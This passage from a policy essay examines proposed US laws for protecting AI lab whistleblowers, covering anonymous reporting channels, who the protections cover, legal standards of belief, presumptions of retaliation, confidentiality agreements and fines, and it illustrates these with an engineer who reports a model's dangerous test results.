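An AI regulator could ask the lawyer to check a work badge or payslip too, and to certify that the client works at the lab. This would guarantee both authenticity and anonymity without any new cryptography. The lawyer could also answer questions and remove details that might identify the client.

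Paying for the lawyer would be harder. SEC whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30% of the money collected when a case brings in more than $1 million, so some lawyers work for a share of the award. A warning that stops a dangerous AI release may not lead to a fine, and then there would be no award to share. An AI whistleblower program would need public funding or lawyers who work for free, as some in AIWI's network do.

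The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting and puts the audit committee in charge of them. The committee must consist of independent directors and can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Ganz and Koch recommend a similar arrangement for AI labs, in which the board governs the channel instead of executives or company lawyers, and employees can ideally write to the board directly.

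Few directors could judge a bioweapons test, but they could hire somebody who can. Delay is a more serious problem, because SB 53 requires reports to reach directors only once a quarter. A better law would require the lab to alert an independent director within a day or two if a report concerned an imminent release.

Two AIWI papers from July 2026, with two authors in common, disagree on whether the law should protect public disclosure. Ganz and Koch advise against it because they consider such protection unprecedented in the United States. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect public disclosure if earlier reports had failed, official channels were futile, or the danger was imminent and serious.

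Both papers overstate how new it would be to protect employees who disclose information publicly. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off certain flights. Congress has accepted the principle for federal employees, though employees of private companies have much weaker rights. Gitau and colleagues' conditions are reasonable, but they wouldn't justify posting instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

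### Which people and dangers should it cover?

SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic dangers covers only covered employees. The Senate bill protects all employees and paid contractors, including former ones. But outside evaluators often test a lab's models without being paid by the lab. If one discovered that the lab had misreported a result, the bill might not protect them, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker.

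Gitau and colleagues would extend whistleblower protection to anyone whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower section. By 2010, according to two of the senators behind that section, the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress then covered subsidiaries' employees, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court extended the protection to contractors' employees.

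If the law protected outsiders who report concerns, a lab might give fewer of them access, which would make its models less safe. Requiring that outsiders have a written agreement with the lab and report to a confidential recipient would reduce that incentive, because the lab would know who had rights and would not have to fear a public leak.

**Dangers that break no law.** Ganz and Koch prefer New York's standard of a substantial and specific danger to the public over SB 53's much higher threshold. The Senate bill uses similar words but also requires that the employer failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want to delete that phrase because, they say, no other federal whistleblower law has it and a lab could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

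They may overstate the burden, because the U.S. Senate bill also protects a worker who reasonably believes that the company's conduct meets the definition. The engineer would need only good reason to think her lab's response was inadequate, not proof that it was. But the phrase could leave her first report unprotected. When she tells her manager that the model answered the reworded questions, the lab hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so it could argue that she reported a danger but no failure. The lab would want her to report that early, and deleting the phrase would protect her when she does.

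Without the phrase "substantial and specific," a worker might claim protection for any product complaint related to safety. The phrase excludes many of those complaints, and courts have interpreted the same words for decades in cases involving government employees.

The Senate bill uses reasonable belief throughout, instead of SB 53's two standards of belief. Ganz and Koch would judge whether a belief is reasonable by what someone with similar expertise would believe. An employee with an honest but secondhand concern might still have no protection.

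The law could instead protect anyone who reports honestly through a confidential channel, and require reasonable belief only for going public. Labs might receive more mistaken reports, but an investigator can close them without harming anyone. An employee deciding whether to use the channel would no longer have to guess how a court would judge her evidence.

### When the lab suspects someone

Like SB 53, the Senate bill may not protect a colleague the lab wrongly blames for a report, because it forbids retaliation for a "lawful act done by the covered individual". Section 1102.5 avoids this problem for reports of lawbreaking, and Australia's Corporations Act covers anyone the employer believes or suspects has reported, or might report. Ganz and Koch recommend covering people an employer perceives as whistleblowers. An employee facing dismissal for poor work might falsely claim that the lab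 suspected him, but he would need evidence.

The employee who actually made the report needs more help with evidence. The Senate bill would make one part of her case easier to prove than it is in California. The bill takes its rules of proof from the same aviation statute as Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees suing under Sarbanes-Oxley don't have to prove retaliatory intent. But Labor Department rules still call for evidence that the employer knew or suspected that the employee had reported.

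Both AIWI papers propose extending California's 90-day presumption of retaliation to the whole country. The presumption wouldn't help the engineer if the lab took five months to work out who she was.

The law could fill that gap with a presumption for small groups. If only a few people could have written a report and the lab dismissed one of them, the court would presume that the lab suspected that person of writing it, unless the lab showed that the people who made the decision did not. The employee would still have to show that the suspicion contributed to the dismissal.

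In the earlier example, the dismissed engineer lost because doubts about whether her manager suspected her cut her chance of proving the link from 75% to 45%. If the law presumed that her manager suspected her and the lab couldn't disprove it, her chance would return to 75% and she would win this step.

Neither of the AIWI papers proposes this rule, and it has a cost. Suppose a lab dismisses 5% of its staff each year for reasons unrelated to any report, and dismissals are independent of one another:

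| People who could have written the report | Chance of at least one unrelated dismissal within 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 34% |
| 40 | 40% | 87% |
| 300 | 98% | Almost 100% |

The lab would seldom have to explain an unrelated dismissal in the first 90 days if there were eight possible authors, but it almost always would if there were 300. Lawmakers should therefore limit the presumption to groups of perhaps 10 or 20, where a manager can also most easily guess the author.

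An employee who expected to lose his job might send a report to benefit from the presumption. The report would still have to meet the belief standard, and the lab could cite a bad review it had written before the report arrived.

The Senate bill also needs a clear deadline. It gives a whistleblower several years to go to court, but she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the aviation procedure that the bill borrows allows only 90 days to do that. An anonymous reporter may not discover until much later that the lab had identified her, so the law should give her at least a year from that discovery.

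### Contracts, equity and fines

Under the Senate bill, employees couldn't sign away their rights, so a lab couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to defeat a protected disclosure. But it could still ask staff to sign an agreement that appeared to forbid one, and many would stay silent because they didn't know it was unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that found this effect.

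The SEC's Rule 21F-17 makes it unlawful to impede someone from reporting to the agency, including through a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act even if the agreement hasn't silenced anyone. It brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues propose copying the rule for AI.

Labs have good reason to keep model weights and unreleased products secret, and a rule like this would still let them. They would only have to add a plain statement that staff can report to the listed recipients.

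A worker who breaks no contract could still face a trade-secret claim, because the existing federal immunity covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity for all protected disclosures. Without it, the law could forbid a lab to fire an engineer for reporting a lawful but dangerous test, yet still let the lab sue her for revealing the result.

Equity is another source of pressure. The median engineer at Anthropic receives about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite. If equity makes up half of an engineer's pay and a court leaves it out, "double" back pay only equals her normal pay. Gitau and colleagues would therefore name equity in the statute. They would also let workers on employer-sponsored visas stay and work in the US for up to two years while a complaint was pending, since dismissal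 could otherwise force them to leave.

California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, and the Senate bill includes no fine. Gitau and colleagues propose fining a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, after a hearing. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million. But a fine that large might make a lab afraid to dismiss someone who was careless with dangerous research. That risk is acceptable only if the lab has a fair chance to prove why it dismissed the person.

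They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to a year in prison for managers who took part, or five years if the employee had reported a serious danger. They expect the threat to deter managers without leading to many prosecutions. But it could hurt anonymous reporters, because a manager who feared prison would be more careful to leave no record of suspecting anyone, and the reporter needs that record to win her own case.

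Fines would work better than lawsuits against breaches of the channel itself, such as forbidden logging or a search for the author. The engineer might never discover a breach, in which case she couldn't sue, but an auditor could find it and report the company to a regulator.

### Secrets, theft and people who stand accused

LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would help companies steal from one another. A competitor could hire an engineer, who would hand over model weights and claim to be a whistleblower. Publicly disclosing a model's dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

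Both arguments are strong against protecting disclosure to anybody, but much weaker against protecting disclosure through a sealed channel. The engineer can report that the model gave useful answers to five reworded questions without attaching the answers, and an investigator with the right clearance can examine them later at the lab. Even so, spies would want to break into a channel that collected reports from several labs. Approval should depend on strong encryption and on storing as little dangerous detail as possible.

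Lawmakers should specify that an employee can keep the evidence reasonably necessary to support a report. Otherwise, a lab could treat one saved email as theft. An employee who copied 10,000 confidential files and reported one real problem would get little protection for taking the other files, because the Senate bill covers only lawful acts of providing information. The bill can help prevent theft, because it protects people who report that a lab's security is too weak.

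The person accused in a report also has rights. The EU directive requires authorities to protect that person's identity during an investigation, and it requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. An American law could also forbid labs from punishing anyone based only on an anonymous report, and require them to show an accused manager the facts against him and let him respond. If the report describes a conversation that nobody else heard, the lab should drop the accusation unless the reporter agrees to come forward or other evidence emerges.

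Anonymity makes it hard to penalize people who lie. The operator could block a liar's credential without learning their name, and a court could order unmasking if someone proved that a report was false and harmful. But a broad power to unmask liars would also frighten honest employees, because a lab can easily call a report it disputes a lie.

### Gaps no statute can close

A law can forbid a manager to search the logs, but it can't stop him from remembering that the engineer objected aloud at a meeting of eight people, which may be enough to identify her. He could keep her off interesting projects or give her a lukewarm reference, and she might never gather enough evidence to sue. AI safety is a small field, so another lab might decide not to hire her because of a rumor. The Senate bill bans blacklisting, but a person can pass on a rumor in conversation without leaving a record.

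Law is also slow. If the lab releases the model on Friday, a court may give the engineer her job back two years later, but that won't make the model safer. An emergency order could stop the release, but only if an official who understood the test read her report in time. Congress can pay for experts, but training more of them would take time.

An American statute would do little for staff abroad, and a foreign operator might ignore an American rule against logging. A foreign court might also order the operator to reveal a name that an American court would protect.

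Above all, employees have to believe the protection works before they will use it. Lawmakers can require labs to tell staff about their rights, and auditors can publish what they find. But an engineer with a mortgage and a visa may still decide that it's too risky to be the first to test a new law.
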